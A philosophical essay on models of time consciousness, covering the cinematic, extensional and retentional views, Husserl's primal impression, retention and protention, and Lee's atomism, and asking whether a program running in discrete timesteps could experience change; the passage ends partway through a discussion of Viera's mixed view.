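# Retentional models of time consciousness and minds that run in discrete steps

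## Three models of temporal experience and a mind that runs in steps

Time consciousness is the awareness of change, succession and duration within experience, such as seeing a friend wave goodbye or hearing one note give way to the next. It differs from inferring that something has changed, as when a person finds a neighbour's dustbin in the middle of the road and concludes that it has moved. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how such awareness is possible, because we seem to perceive only what is present, but change takes time and the present, strictly speaking, has no length.

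The question also arises for digital minds, if there can be any. Such a mind would consist in the running of a computer program, which proceeds in discrete steps. Whether a single step could contain an experience of change, or only a long run of steps could, depends on which account of time consciousness is correct. Philosophers developed these accounts with human listeners and viewers in mind, so the claims below about programs are inferred from how the accounts are defined.

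### Hearing C give way to D

When a piano plays the note C and then the note D, a listener normally hears each note and also hears D follow C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) uses this example to distinguish a succession of experiences, which is one experience after another, from an experience of succession, in which the listener hears one note follow the other. If hearing C and hearing D are entirely separate episodes, they do not amount to hearing D follow C, even when they happen in that order in the same person.

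William James gave the point its best-known wording in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890): "A succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession." He took the supporting argument from the earlier writer Volkmann. Volkmann argued that when one idea follows another, consciousness exchanges the first for the second, and neither idea contains the fact that the second came after the first. He concluded that grasping their order requires a further act of thinking that takes in both ideas at once.

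Some of these claims are more secure than others. The philosopher Ian Phillips (2018), in *Consciousness, Time, and Memory*, identifies the one that nobody should dispute, that some successions of experiences do not make up an experience of succession. Someone who hears a robin in the early morning and a nightingale late that evening does not experience one song as following the other. Most writers on the subject think it is not enough for the experiences to occur close together in one person, and require some unified grasp of the two sounds. Volkmann also requires the grasp to be simultaneous, and the models disagree about this further requirement. Christoph Hoerl (2013), in *A Succession of Feelings, in and of Itself, is Not a Feeling*, found three different arguments behind James's slogan and concluded that whatever is right in it probably does not favor either of the two main rival theories.

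In 1984, Izchak Miller named the principle of simultaneous awareness, which holds that to be aware of a succession, one must be aware of it at a single moment. He also described a principle of presentational concurrence, which holds that an experience lasts exactly as long as what is experienced. Each principle sounds reasonable, but together they make it impossible to hear the note D follow the note C, because the awareness and the succession would both have to fit into the same moment. Defenders of any model must therefore give something up, and one can sort the models by what their defenders give up.

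### Cinematic, extensional and retentional models

The standard division into three comes from Barry Dainton, who wrote the encyclopedia entry and who himself defends an extensional view.

On the cinematic model, experience is a series of momentary states with static contents, like the frames of a film. One state contains C and a later state contains D, but no state contains D following C, so we never perceive succession. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid accepted this consequence. He argued that the senses reach only the present point of time, and that a point has no room for succession, so nobody could observe a body moving without the help of memory. Philippe Chuard, a present-day defender of the model, argues that people think they perceive succession because the states come quickly, their contents change by small degrees, earlier states leave memories, and nobody notices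 the gaps.

Dainton objects with a thought experiment in which five people stand in a row facing a tennis match with their eyes shut, and each in turn opens them for an instant. Together they get five glimpses of the game in the right order, but none of them sees the ball move. If a single person's stream of consciousness consists of equally isolated glimpses, that person ought not to see motion either.

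The comparison is a little unfair to Reid and Chuard, since the five spectators share no memories and both philosophers rely on memory. But memory may not be enough. Phillips borrows C. D. Broad's contrast between seeing the second hand of a clock move and noticing that the hour hand has moved. The viewer sees the hour hand's present position and remembers a different one, which is exactly what the memory account provides, but doesn't see the hand move. The analogy with film doesn't help either, because the audience never experiences the stills on the screen as stills.

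It follows that a digital mind could experience C or D in a timestep, but no number of further timesteps would turn these experiences into a perception of the change from C to D. At most, they could give the mind the impression of having perceived a change.

Extensional theorists accept that we perceive succession but reject the principle of simultaneous awareness. In 1897, William Stern called the principle a "dogma". He thought a mental act could be a single whole even though its parts occur at different times. The experience of C followed by D then lasts about as long as the tones do, and we hear C in its earlier part and D in its later part. Phillips (2014), in *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, defends a view of this kind based on the everyday observation that someone who has just watched a traffic light go from amber to red can easily say which of the two experiences came first.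 People seem to know the order of their experiences, and to find it the same as the order of what they experienced.

Extensional theorists must explain what binds the earlier part of an experience to the later part. Dainton says they stand in a basic relation of being experienced together, which can hold between experiences at different times as well as at the same time. Simon Prosser has replied that he cannot tell what this would be like for experiences at different times, unless it is just short-term memory retaining the earlier one. On any extensional view, one timestep is too short to be an experience of C giving way to D. It could only be part of such an experience, which would span many timesteps.

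Retentional theorists keep simultaneous awareness and give up concurrence. They hold that a state of awareness is momentary, or nearly so, but that its content spans a short stretch of time. When D sounds, one state presents D as happening and C as just past. James illustrates this with a drawing. A horizontal line represents the stream of thinking as it actually runs, and the length of a perpendicular raised at any point on the line represents the stretch of time the thinker has in mind at that point. A state at a single point on the line can therefore present a considerable stretch of time.

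An obvious objection is that if C and D are in consciousness at the same moment, the listener should hear a chord. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, answered that the two tones appear in different manners, which he explained using the notions of primal impression, retention and protention. Everything distinctive about the retentional model depends on whether this answer succeeds, because the model requires that tones can be presented simultaneously without being presented as simultaneous.

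If it succeeds, a single timestep could carry an experience of C giving way to D. The retentional model lies between its rivals because it combines the brief states of the cinematic model with the temporally extended contents of the extensional one.

A mind that runs in steps need not be cinematic. Its states are discrete, but cinematic and retentional theorists disagree about what the states present, and a discrete state could present a stretch of time. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, in a 2015 statement of integrated information theory, describe consciousness as a discrete succession of "snapshots" of about a hundred milliseconds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as a cinematic view. It is also doubtful that human consciousness is discrete. A 2018 review by White found that the hypothesis of perceptual frames had not been refuted but faced difficulties, partly because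 the evidence supports no consistent frame length.

### States, updates and two kinds of time

With a program, the steps are there by design. Its state is everything it has stored at a given point that bears on what it does next. An update is the computation that takes the stored state together with any new input and produces the next state:

next state = F(current state, new input)

where F is the program's fixed rule. A timestep is one such update. The steps meant here are those of the program. Inside a single update the processor may go through millions of cycles and move data between chips, and all of that counts as happening within one step. Whether this is the right level at which to look for experience is a serious question, and for present purposes the answer is a stipulation.

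Each timestep represents some amount of time within the program, and simulated time is the sum of these amounts. Clock time is the time shown by a clock beside the machine. The two can differ by any factor. If each timestep represents 1 ms, a slow machine that needs 10 ms per update takes 5 seconds to simulate 500 ms, while a fast one that needs 0.1 ms takes 50 ms. Both machines go through the same sequence of states as long as the inputs arrive at the same timesteps.

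Human experience already requires a similar distinction. *The Specious Present*, a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates the clock duration of a stimulus from the clock duration of the experience it causes, and both from the duration the subject feels. A flash lasting 1 ms can produce a visual experience of 100 to 400 ms, and a minute watching a pan come to the boil can feel much longer than a minute. Simulated time is a count that the program keeps, and it is a further assumption that 500 ms of it would feel to a digital mind the way half a second feels to a person.

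Every update takes some clock time, so a timestep has some duration. A retentional theorist can accept this. Geoff Lee, who holds a view close to the retentional model, identifies experiences with neural processes, which always take a little time. He calls such an experience "atomic" if it has no shorter experiences as parts. A timestep that carried a whole experience, with no shorter experiences inside it, would fit that description.

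### How long the specious present lasts

The specious present is the short stretch of time that a person experiences as a whole. James made the term famous and credited it to "E. R. Clay". Holly Andersen, in *The Development of the ‘Specious Present’ and James’ Views on Temporal Experience*, identifies Clay as E. Robert Kelly, a Boston cigar manufacturer interested in philosophy, who anonymously published the book containing the term in 1882.

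Estimates of the length of the specious present vary by a factor of forty. Among philosophers, Galen Strawson suggests about 300 ms, Dainton half a second or less, and Michael Lockwood a second to a second and a half. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Vittorio Benussi estimated 0.75 seconds from experiments with very brief displays. Ernst Pöppel estimates 2 to 3 seconds and claims that several kinds of experiment converge on this figure. James went as high as a dozen seconds.

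The largest numbers probably don't measure the direct experience of change. James's figure of 12 seconds comes from experiments in which listeners heard a series of rapid strokes and had to recognise it when it came again. They could manage 40 strokes at intervals of 0.3 seconds, or 12 seconds in all, which shows how long a series people can group and remember. Pöppel's evidence doesn't concern the direct experience of change either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. People reproduce durations accurately up to 2 or 3 seconds and less accurately beyond. They hear the even clicks of a metronome in groups that last up to about 2.5 seconds. An ambiguous drawing, such as one that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, flips about every 3 seconds. The encyclopedia suggests clapping three times, a second apart, and asking whether the first clap is still within hearing at the third.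 Most people will probably say no, but the test relies on introspection, so it would be hard to argue with someone who said yes.

Such a figure also measures different things in different models. Andersen distinguishes the duration of an experience's content from the duration of the act of experiencing. For an extensional theorist, a specious present of half a second is an experience that lasts roughly half a second. For a retentional theorist, only the content spans half a second, and the state with that content may end almost at once. In a program, "window" can mean the stretch of simulated time that one state's content covers.

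The rest of the discussion uses round numbers, with timesteps of 1 ms of simulated time and a window of 500 ms, so one window spans 500 steps. This window is at the top of Dainton's range and between Strawson's and Lockwood's estimates. The timestep is much shorter than human hearing or sight needs, because people perceive two very brief stimuli as successive only if they are at least about 30 ms apart.

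If C sounds for the first 250 steps and D for the next 250, no step on the cinematic model contains more than one tone. On the extensional model, an experience of both tones in full takes all 500 steps. On the retentional model, leaving anticipation aside, the window reaches back from the current step. Step 251 therefore has both C and D in its window, and so does every later step up to step 749, whose window still includes the last millisecond of C. C gives way to D in 499 states, although the change happened only once. This leads to the repetition objection, that a retentional mind would hear the same change hundreds of times.

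## Husserl's account: primal impression, retention and protention

Husserl developed his account by criticising that of his teacher Franz Brentano, whose lectures he attended between 1884 and 1886. Brentano proposed that a listener is aware at each moment of the current sound and of a series of representations of the sounds just before it. If the note D follows C, for example, a representation of C accompanies the sound of D. Brentano called this awareness of the earlier sounds *proteraesthesis*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

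Brentano never published his theory. In *Vorlesungen zur Phänomenologie des inneren Zeitbewußtseins*, Husserl (1928) reconstructed it from Brentano's lectures. In this reconstruction, memory images attach to every perception by a law without exceptions, and temporal characters modify the images so that they present something past. Husserl was criticizing Brentano's theory as he understood it. Brentano changed his mind several times, and Sandmeyer (2021), in *A Contemporaneous Criticism of Husserl's Time Lectures*, recounts Oskar Kraus's 1930 complaint that Husserl had made errors about Brentano.

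Husserl objected that the representation of C belongs to the listener's present state just as much as the hearing of D does. Attaching a mark meaning "past" to something present doesn't make anyone aware of the past. *Sync-ing in the Stream of Experience* (Gallagher, 2003) quotes a 1909 text in which Husserl wrote that "the now cannot stand before me as not-now". If it could, the same contents could count as both simultaneous and successive, which he thought evidently impossible.

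By then the objection also counted against Husserl's own early theory. He had held that perception combines sensory material, which is not in itself *of* anything, with an interpretation that makes it a perception of some object. Someone looking at an inkpot has certain sensations and interprets them as an inkpot. To explain how a listener hears C as past, he supposed that the listener interprets something now in the mind as a past tone. But as Hoerl (2013) explains in *Husserl, the Absolute Flow, and Temporal Experience*, sensory material has to be present for anyone to interpret it, so on this theory the listener is aware only of the present.

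On Hoerl's reading, Husserl then gave up the idea that anything sensory stands in for C. Being aware of C as just past is one of the ways experience can be directed at something. Gallagher illustrates the distinction between an experience and its object with a viewer who sees a cat on a mat, where only the seeing happens in the viewer. Similarly, the awareness of C as past can occur while D sounds, although C itself no longer occurs in any form. This is Husserl's answer to the worry about the chord, because to hear a chord the listener would have to hear both tones as sounding now.

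### The moment at which the third tone sounds

Suppose a melody consists of the notes C, D and E, and E has just begun. Husserl distinguishes three aspects of the listener's consciousness at that moment.

The primal impression is the awareness of only the part of E that is sounding at that moment, not the whole note, most of which is still to come. Zahavi (2010), in *Inner (Time-)Consciousness*, stresses that a primal impression never occurs in isolation and could not by itself let anyone perceive something that lasts or changes. A listener who had only primal impressions would be no better off than Dainton's spectators with their single glimpses of the tennis match.

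Retention is the awareness of D as just past and of C as a little further back. It is why the listener hears E as the next note of a rising phrase, and why the same E would sound different after G and F. Retention also works within a single note. Halfway through E, the listener retains its first half, and so hears E as having gone on for a while.

Protention is the awareness of what is about to come. In a familiar tune it can anticipate a definite next note, and in an unfamiliar one it may be no more than an openness to something further. Protention is easiest to notice when it fails. If the pianist hits a wrong note after E, the listener is startled even without having consciously predicted the next note. *Husserl's Melody of Internal Time* (Shores, 2009) discusses passages elsewhere in Husserl's work that analyse such disappointments. In Husserl's analysis, the sense of what actually happens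 overpowers the sense of what the listener expected, which remains in consciousness as something crossed out.

Every moment of hearing includes primal impression, retention and protention, and only their contents change. The terms past, present and future apply to the notes. Husserl doesn't hold that retention is past or that protention is future.

### The time diagram

Husserl drew this structure as a diagram. Points C, D and E lie from left to right on a horizontal line and stand for the primal impressions of the three notes, in the order they occur. A vertical line down from E stands for everything in the melody that the listener is aware of when E sounds. With a prime for each degree of pastness, it reads E, D′, C″ from top to bottom. A shorter vertical line under D reads D, C′. A slanting line from C through C′ to C″ traces the first note sinking into the past.

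C has two primes when E sounds because the listener reaches it through the hearing of D. When D sounded, the listener was already retaining C. When E sounds, the listener retains that whole earlier phase of hearing, including the retention of C that belonged to it. C″ is therefore the retention of a retention. In a notation that is not Husserl's, with R for "retention of":

phase at C = C

phase at D = D + R(C)

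phase at E = E + R(D + R(C))

The nesting gives the order of the notes. D lies one layer deep and C lies two layers deep, so C needs no separate label to mark it as the earlier note.

The notation proceeds by steps, which simplifies Husserl in an important way. He believed that the phases of consciousness form a continuum, and wrote that conscious life does not assemble itself "link by link into a chain". A mind that ran in timesteps would be such a chain, so applying his structure to one goes beyond anything he claimed. If each timestep lasted 1 ms and each note lasted 250 steps, the last millisecond of C would lie 251 layers deep at the first step of E. It would be a mistake to look for 251 separate retentions in that state. Gallagher warns that Husserl's talk of retentions of retentions leads readers into this mistake, and says that retention gives a single access to the recent past, even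 when that past contains a definite sequence.

As a note sinks, it grows less distinct until it drops out of the field. Notes struck together sink at the same pace, so a chord remains a chord as it recedes. The diagram has no scale in milliseconds. Husserl opened his lectures by setting clock time aside, and he held that the experienced now is not a point in objective time. Any specific duration for retention, such as 500 ms, therefore has to come from another source.

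### Retention, recollection and echoes

If the listener goes through the melody in her head the next day, she recollects it. Husserl called recollection secondary memory and retention primary memory. The recollected melody runs from C to E again, and Husserl found protentions within the recollection as well. People can choose to recollect, and he devoted a section of the 1928 text to the "freedom" of recollection, but nobody chooses to retain D while E sounds. Retaining D is part of hearing the melody, whereas recollection brings back something that has already gone.

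John Brough, who translated Husserl's writings on time, says that retention "presents the absent in its absence". For Husserl, retention does not preserve the earlier sensation in a weakened form. The soft ringing that follows a bell's stroke and the after-image left by a bright lamp are both present sensations, not retentions. The listener hears a soft sound that is occurring now, and making it softer would not make it past.

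Zahavi makes the same point with a pedestrian crossing the street. As we watch him, we retain a sense of where he has just been, and this affects how his present position looks. He doesn't seem to appear from nowhere at each new position, and we don't have to recall where he was a moment ago. We don't see his earlier positions in the way we see his present one, since he would then fill the whole stretch of road he has crossed. We also don't see a row of ghostly pedestrians trailing behind him.

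Dainton thinks experience is evidence against retention. When he snaps his fingers, the sound is there and then gone. When he turns his head away from a coffee cup, the cup moves to the edge of his visual field and disappears, and he doesn't see it fade into the past. Gallagher replies that these observations count only against a lingering sensation. Retaining the snap means having the sense that one has just snapped one's fingers, which Dainton doesn't deny having. The reply seems right, but it still describes retention mostly in terms of what it isn't.

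Husserl added one positive condition, that no retention can occur without an earlier impression, although many present-day retentional theorists reject it, as Phillips notes.

### How the stream is aware of itself

When E sounds, the listener retains the previous phase of hearing, which was a hearing of D. Husserl concluded that retention is directed at both the past note and the past phase of hearing. Commentators call the first direction transverse and the second, which runs back along the stream of consciousness, longitudinal. The same retentions allow a listener to attend to the melody or to the passing of her own experience of it.

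Husserl needed the longitudinal direction to avoid a regress. If hearing a melody takes time, then the hearing has earlier and later phases, and a succession of phases is not by itself an awareness of succession. If a further act of awareness has to gather these phases together, and that act also takes time, then it has phases too, and something else must gather those. According to Gallagher, Husserl raised this problem against Stern, who had not explained what unifies the parts of a lasting act.

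With longitudinal retention, nothing outside the stream has to gather its phases together. The phase at E retains the phase at D, which had retained the phase at C, so each phase includes an awareness of the stretch of the stream that led up to it. In Husserl's words, the self-appearance of the flow "does not require a second flow". He admitted that the idea of a stream of consciousness producing its own unity may seem shocking, or even absurd at first.

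Longitudinal retention reaches only the phases that have already passed, so it can't explain how the listener is aware of the phase she is in. To explain that awareness, Zahavi draws on Husserl's view that every experience is conscious as one undergoes it, before any reflection. We always begin reflecting on an experience slightly after it has started, and we can recognize that it was already under way only because we retain its beginning.

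*Inner time consciousness and pre reflective self awareness* reports a different reading by the philosopher Ernst Tugendhat, who took Husserl to treat self-awareness as an inner perception, in which one experience perceives another. If that were so, the regress would start again with the perceiving experience. Zahavi points out that Husserl came to distinguish inner perception, which is reflection, from an inner consciousness that precedes it. This blocks the regress, but mainly by assuming that experiences are conscious of themselves from the start. Retention extends that self-awareness backwards along the stream and does not create it.

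### Whether a phase could exist on its own

Husserl is the most famous source of the retentional model, but his readers disagree about whether he thought a momentary state could be enough for an experience of succession. The diagram makes it look as if he did, because everything the listener is aware of at E lies on one vertical line. Izchak Miller and Dainton read him this way and attribute the principle of simultaneous awareness to him.

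Gallagher replies that they treat a stronger and a weaker principle as one. The stronger principle is that an awareness of succession takes place in a single act without duration, which holds all its contents simultaneously. Husserl found this principle in Brentano and rejected it. The weaker principle is only that, at any instant while a listener is continuously aware of a tone, they are aware of some stretch of it. Husserl accepted this, because each phase of awareness has retention and protention in its structure. It doesn't follow that a phase could occur without the rest of the awareness it belongs to.

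Husserl's texts give Gallagher good support. Husserl said in 1905 that "the perception of duration itself presupposes the duration of perception". In the passages that Shores collects, he calls the momentary act an "abstractum" and says that a single point by itself is nothing. A perception of a melody consists of overlapping acts that fuse together, none of which counts as a perception on its own. He compares the now to a perfectly pure red, the limit that a series of ever purer reds approaches. In another passage, though, he allows the now some width and describes it as a small field.

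This can make Husserl sound like an extensional theorist, and Phillips argues that Husserl's version of retentionalism threatens Dainton's distinction between retentional and extensional models. But Gailhac (2021) describes in *Intuition, mélodie, temporalité* how Husserl rejected Stern's theory as well as Brentano's. Husserl agreed with Stern that acts must last for a time, but he thought each phase of an act must also retain the phases before it.

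His later remarks are harder to interpret. Zahavi quotes him as saying that "the consciousness of the now is not itself now" and that retention is not simultaneous with it. On this view, words such as "momentary" and "lasting" apply to notes, and to experiences such as a pang of joy, but not to the underlying flow through which we are aware of them. Dainton finds these writings obscure. The 1928 text adds to the difficulty because it combines the 1905 lectures with supplementary studies that run to 1910, a period when Husserl was changing his mind.

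On Hoerl's more straightforward interpretation, Husserl was trying to combine two ideas, that experience represents a stretch of time and that experience must itself unfold over time. How things seem to the listener when E sounds would then depend partly on how they seemed when C and D sounded. A phase cut off from its predecessors would lack the content it has in the stream, even if it were otherwise unchanged. Huang (2019), in *A Mereological Perspective on Husserl's Account of Time-Consciousness*, similarly describes the flow as a whole whose parts interpenetrate. Hoerl is less sure that Husserl had good grounds for preferring this account to an extensional one. He suspects that Husserl's main motive was idealism about time, which few of today's retentional theorists would want to rely on.

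Gallagher has the stronger argument about what Husserl believed, although he concedes that Husserl sometimes writes as if we could find the cross-sections in experience. Later theorists, such as Lee with his atomic experiences, can disagree with Husserl. But anyone who says that a single timestep of a program could contain a complete experience of C giving way to D can't cite Husserl in support.

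### The charge of stipulation

Dainton has a further objection, which applies on any reading of Husserl. A theory of this kind needs something that occurs now but presents the past, doesn't sound like an echo and requires no effort of recall. Husserl says that consciousness contains retentions with exactly these features, but Dainton worries that Husserl has merely stipulated this. Dainton asks whether anyone can detect primal impressions, retentions and protentions in their own experience "performing their intricate dance", and suspects that they are a theoretical construction that goes well beyond what experience reveals. In *Time in experience*, his reply to Gallagher, he repeats his earlier conclusion that accounts like Husserl's are fundamentally flawed.

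Zahavi compared the two philosophers in *Perception of Duration Presupposes Duration of Perception* (2007). In his later chapter, he argues for retention from ordinary experience. We hear melodies and see people cross the street, and we couldn't do either if we perceived only what exists right now. Since we don't do it by recollecting, and the past phases aren't present in the way the current one is, perception itself must include an awareness of what has just passed, which is called retention. On Husserl's view, retention lets us hear the past note as past but is never itself heard, which is why we can't find it as a separate item.

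Gallagher adds that retention is an abstraction from a description of listening, and that one should judge it by whether the description fits. He also makes the same objection to Dainton's own model, in which experiences overlap in time, because he can't find overlapping experiences when he listens to music either. He thinks Dainton explains the flow of experience mainly by saying that experience flows.

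These replies show that Husserl had grounds for the features he gave retention. Hearing a melody does involve some awareness of the notes just gone, and the features describe that awareness. But the replies don't show that each phase of hearing must include it, which extensional theorists deny. On the extensional view, the listener is aware of C and D when E sounds because the experience of all three is still going on. Zahavi's argument also doesn't explain what makes a present state an awareness of C as past, when C itself has stopped.

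## How a momentary state can represent a stretch of time

Husserl's account leaves open what makes a present state an awareness of a tone that has already stopped. Defenders of retentional models today often answer that the state represents the tone, and that representations are commonly about things that are absent or over. For example, a diary entry that reads "it rained all week" describes seven days, but it doesn't need to last seven days to do so.

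In philosophy, a vehicle is something that represents, and its content is what it represents. A vehicle need not have the properties it represents. The word "red" need not be red, so a state can similarly represent a second without lasting a second. Arstila notes in *Explanation in theories of the specious present* (2023) that vehicle and content have the same duration on the extensional model but different durations on the retentional one. The order of events can also differ between vehicle and content. Phillips quotes Daniel Dennett's advice to "distinguish time represented from time of representing". Dennett thinks a person could experience a flash as coming before a bang even if the parts of the experience occurred in the opposite order.

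*The Fragmentary Model of Temporal Experience and the Mirroring Constraint* (Viera, 2019) gives the example of Susan, who has to keep track of whether event *a* or event *b* comes first but can't observe either. One device sounds a tone for each event, in the order they happen. Another device shows her two lights. The first is blue or green, depending on which event came first, and the second is a shade between yellow and red, depending on how much time passed between the events. Susan learns the same thing from either device, even though the lights don't appear one after the other as *a* and *b* did.

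Representationalists about perception hold that to perceive is to be in a state that represents one's surroundings as being a certain way. Many of them think a state gets its content from its relations to the world. Viera illustrates Fred Dretske's theory of content with a fuel gauge, which carries information about the tank because of how the two are connected. Such theories don't require the vehicle, the state that carries the content, to be arranged in time in any particular way. A representationalist can therefore accept Husserl's complaint against Brentano that everything in the listener's present state is itself present, because the past tone C is represented by that state and is not part of it.

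If this is right, a 1 ms timestep could in principle have content that spans 500 ms. But representing the past is not enough for perceiving it. A historian's belief about the fall of Rome represents something past, and so does the memory that Reid relied on. In *Temporal experience and the philosophy of perception*, Hoerl points out that adding arrows for what the person remembers at each moment makes the usual diagram of the cinematic model look just like that of the retentional model. He suggests that the models really differ in how they conceive of perception. A retentional theorist needs a state in which the person perceives the whole stretch.

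### Lee's atomic experiences

Geoffrey Lee's atomism is a detailed proposal of this kind. Lee concludes in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* (2014) that temporal experiences are "temporally unstructured atoms". When a listener hears the note C give way to D, a single experience presents both notes and their order. This experience is not made up of an experience of C followed by an experience of D. The listener perceives all of what it presents, rather than perceiving D while remembering C.

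In *Consciousness and the Passage of Time*, Lee calls his account similar in some ways to Husserl's, but he reaches it by a different method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him describing this method as "bottom-up", meaning that the way the brain processes temporal information should decide the matter. His term "atom" can mislead, because his atoms have contents that span a stretch of time, whereas *Atomism and the Contents of Experience* (2014) uses "atomism" for the view that experience contains only snapshots.

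The atoms still take a little time, because Lee holds that an experience occupies the same interval as the physical process that realizes it, meaning the process it consists in or depends on at the time. Builes and Impagnatiello call this the Temporal Identity Principle in *Experience and Time*. As an illustration, an atom might last 50 ms and present half a second. An extensional theorist would object that the atom lacks the right parts, whatever its length. The disputed requirement, which Viera calls the mirroring constraint, is that an experience of a sequence must have parts that correspond to the stages of the sequence, with the same temporal relations between them.

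If an experience takes time but contains no shorter experiences, it is unclear when the subject becomes conscious. If a sleeper's first experience of the morning lasts 50 ms, is she conscious after 20 ms, when the process that realizes the experience is incomplete? Builes and Impagnatiello imagine a person looking at a red wall, and a perfect duplicate looking at an identical wall in a room that a bomb destroys immediately after noon. They find it absurd that the duplicate could fail to be conscious at noon because of what happens afterwards. They conclude that the duplicate must be conscious at noon because of an experience that doesn't need any time after noon.

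If every basic experience lasts at least some fixed time L, and whether someone is conscious now doesn't depend on the future, then anyone conscious at noon must have been conscious throughout the preceding L. The same reasoning applies at the start of that interval, and so on backwards, so the person must always have been conscious. Builes and Impagnatiello avoid this conclusion by rejecting the minimum length. Lee could instead accept that whether someone is conscious now depends partly on the next few milliseconds, which is strange but perhaps tolerable at that scale. Extensional theorists who treat half a second as the basic unit of experience face the same puzzle over a longer interval.

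### The trace-integration argument

Lee's main argument begins with a practical problem for the brain. When someone sees distant lightning and then hears thunder, the flash is over by the time the thunder arrives. A past event can affect what the brain does now only through a trace it has left, so without one the brain would process the thunder as if there had been no flash. Lee uses the term "trace integration" for the combining of such traces into a current representation. Following Mauk and Buonomano, he describes the brain as turning patterns spread over time into codes that depend on which neurons in a population are active, or on how fast they fire.

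Viera quotes the argument in seven steps, which run as follows in paraphrase:

1. Speech, general reasoning and the high-level control of movement can use temporal information only if the brain has trace-integrated it.
2. Without strong evidence to the contrary, we should assume that these processes have access to the contents of experience.
3. We should therefore assume that the output of trace integration realizes the temporal information in consciousness.
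4. A trace-integrated representation represents all the components of its content at the same time, or over the same interval.
5. Experiences whose realizers have the same timing have the same timing themselves.
6. So the experiential parts of a temporal experience all have the same timing.
7. So temporal experiences are atomic.

Trace integration is hard to deny. When a person says "the thunder came after the flash", something in her brain must reflect both events as she begins to speak. Viera accepts this much, and an extensional theorist can too.

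The move from processing to experience in step 3 is much less secure. In their report on a 2013 workshop in Toronto at which Lee spoke, Connolly, Arsenault and colleagues ask how we could know that a neural process realizes an experience rather than causing it or resulting from it. Perhaps the experience is the extended process in which the brain registers first the flash and then the thunder, and the integrated trace that comes afterwards only enables the person to report it. The contents of the experience would then be accessible, as step 2 requires, but the experience would be extended in time even if the trace were momentary.

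Lee could reply that the extended process affects what the person says and thinks only through the trace, so it is simpler to identify the experience with the trace. But an experience of red also affects speech through later brain states, and this is no reason to identify it with the last state before speech. Trace integration makes atomism a reasonable hypothesis about where the experience occurs, but the experience could still occur in the earlier, extended process. Connolly and colleagues note that the same uncertainty affects the claim that experiences take time, since the extended neural events might merely cause an instantaneous experience.

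Step 5 is trivial for anyone who identifies experiences with brain processes. Builes and Impagnatiello argue that it is also natural for those who think brain processes ground experiences, by analogy with a party, which lasts exactly as long as the guests' activity that grounds it. They think the most plausible way to resist the step is dualism. A dualist, who thinks experiences are not physical, can say that an experience occurs at the end of the corresponding brain process or even after it.

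### Why the contents do not seem simultaneous

If one state holds the lightning and the thunder together, it doesn't follow that the person experiences them as simultaneous, the way Husserl's listener would hear a chord. The parts of the vehicle can exist at the same time even when its content is that one event came before the other. Susan's two lights, for example, shine at the same time, but she doesn't conclude that *a* and *b* happened at the same time.

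This reply explains why the contents need not seem simultaneous, but not how they come to seem successive. Susan knows what the colours mean and works out the order from them. Nobody reads the listener's brain state in this way, and the listener doesn't work out that D followed C. The lights show that a vehicle without earlier and later parts can carry information about order, but not that such a state could be an experience of order.

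Benovsky (2012), in *The Present vs. the Specious Present*, describes a more specific proposal using Broad's term "presentedness", the quality of appearing to us as present. As we watch a skier come down a mountain, her last few positions are all part of what we experience, but the latest appears most present and the earlier ones less so. Degrees of presentedness would put the positions in order, but it isn't clear why a less present position should look earlier instead of merely fainter. Husserl's distinction between a retained tone and a soft one was meant to avoid this confusion. A representationalist can instead say that perception represents order directly, as vision represents one cup as being to the left of another.

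In *Atomism, Extensionalism and Temporal Presence*, Rashbrook-Cooper argues that atomists can't account for two features of perception together. One is temporal presence, roughly that what we perceive seems to be going on now. The other is that we can't distinguish when a perceptual experience occurs from when its object seems to occur. If a listener hears C and then D, and the atom presents C as past, then C doesn't seem to be going on now, and she should be able to notice that her experience comes later than C. If the atom presents both tones as equally present, it is hard to see how it also presents their order. An atomist can answer that only the whole stretch seems present, and that the tones are ordered within it.

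### Whether experience can differ from how it seems in time

Phillips rejects the comparison with the word "red". A stream of consciousness consists of events that come before and after one another, so experience plainly takes place in time, though it isn't red or square. He argues that temporal properties are the only ones that experience and its objects clearly share. We can therefore sensibly ask how the order of our experiences relates to the order of what we experience.

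Phillips's own answer, which he calls the naïve view, is that experience takes its temporal structure from the events we witness. When we misperceive their order or relative length, the experience has the structure the events appear to have. Lee objects that views of this type confuse contents with vehicles. Phillips replies that he distinguishes the two and claims that they match, which seems fair.

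Phillips supports the match between the timing of experience and the timing of what is experienced with examples such as a traffic light changing from amber to red. Someone who hears two knocks at the door can also say whether their experience of the first lasted longer than their experience of the second, but we would reject the question of which of two experiences was redder. Phillips infers that anyone who denies the match must think we are systematically wrong about our own experience.

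One reply is that introspection never reveals experience itself. Michael Tye argues that when we attend to our experience of the Pacific Ocean's intense blue, we find only the ocean and its colour. Phillips answers that examples about colour can't settle a question about time if time is the case in which experience does share properties with its objects.

In reply, Viera agrees that we make true judgments about the order of our experiences, but he thinks we infer them from the order of events. If we could observe the timing of experience independently, it should sometimes seem to differ from the apparent timing of events, but he knows of no case in which it does. Phillips himself accepts that our awareness of the order of our experiences may depend on our awareness of the order of events.

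The inference is valid only if a state can't represent amber followed by red without having parts in that order. This would follow if representations had to resemble what they represent, as a paint swatch resembles the paint in the tin, but it doesn't follow from Dretske's theory. And the reason for applying a resemblance theory to time, but not to colour, is the belief that experience matches its objects in time, which Phillips needs to prove. Viera's argument defeats Phillips's proof, but it doesn't show that experience fails to match its objects in time.

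An atomist can also agree with most of what people say about traffic lights. If the light stays amber for three seconds and the window is half a second, the viewer has many experiences of amber alone before any experience that includes red, so she is right that her experience of amber came first. Atomists and extensional theorists disagree only about the half second or so in which single experiences present both colours, and introspection probably cannot settle what happens on that scale.

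### Viera's mixed view

Viera thinks both sides are wrong to look for one account of all temporal experience, because the brain has several ways of timing things. In a 1999 study he cites, the drugs haloperidol and midazolam both made people worse at discriminating durations of about a second, but only haloperidol impaired discrimination at about 50 ms. Magnetic stimulation of part of the frontal cortex disrupts the timing of seconds, while stimulation of the cerebellum disrupts the timing of milliseconds. Rapid eye movements shorten the apparent duration of things seen but not of things heard, and they don't affect the perception of rhythm.

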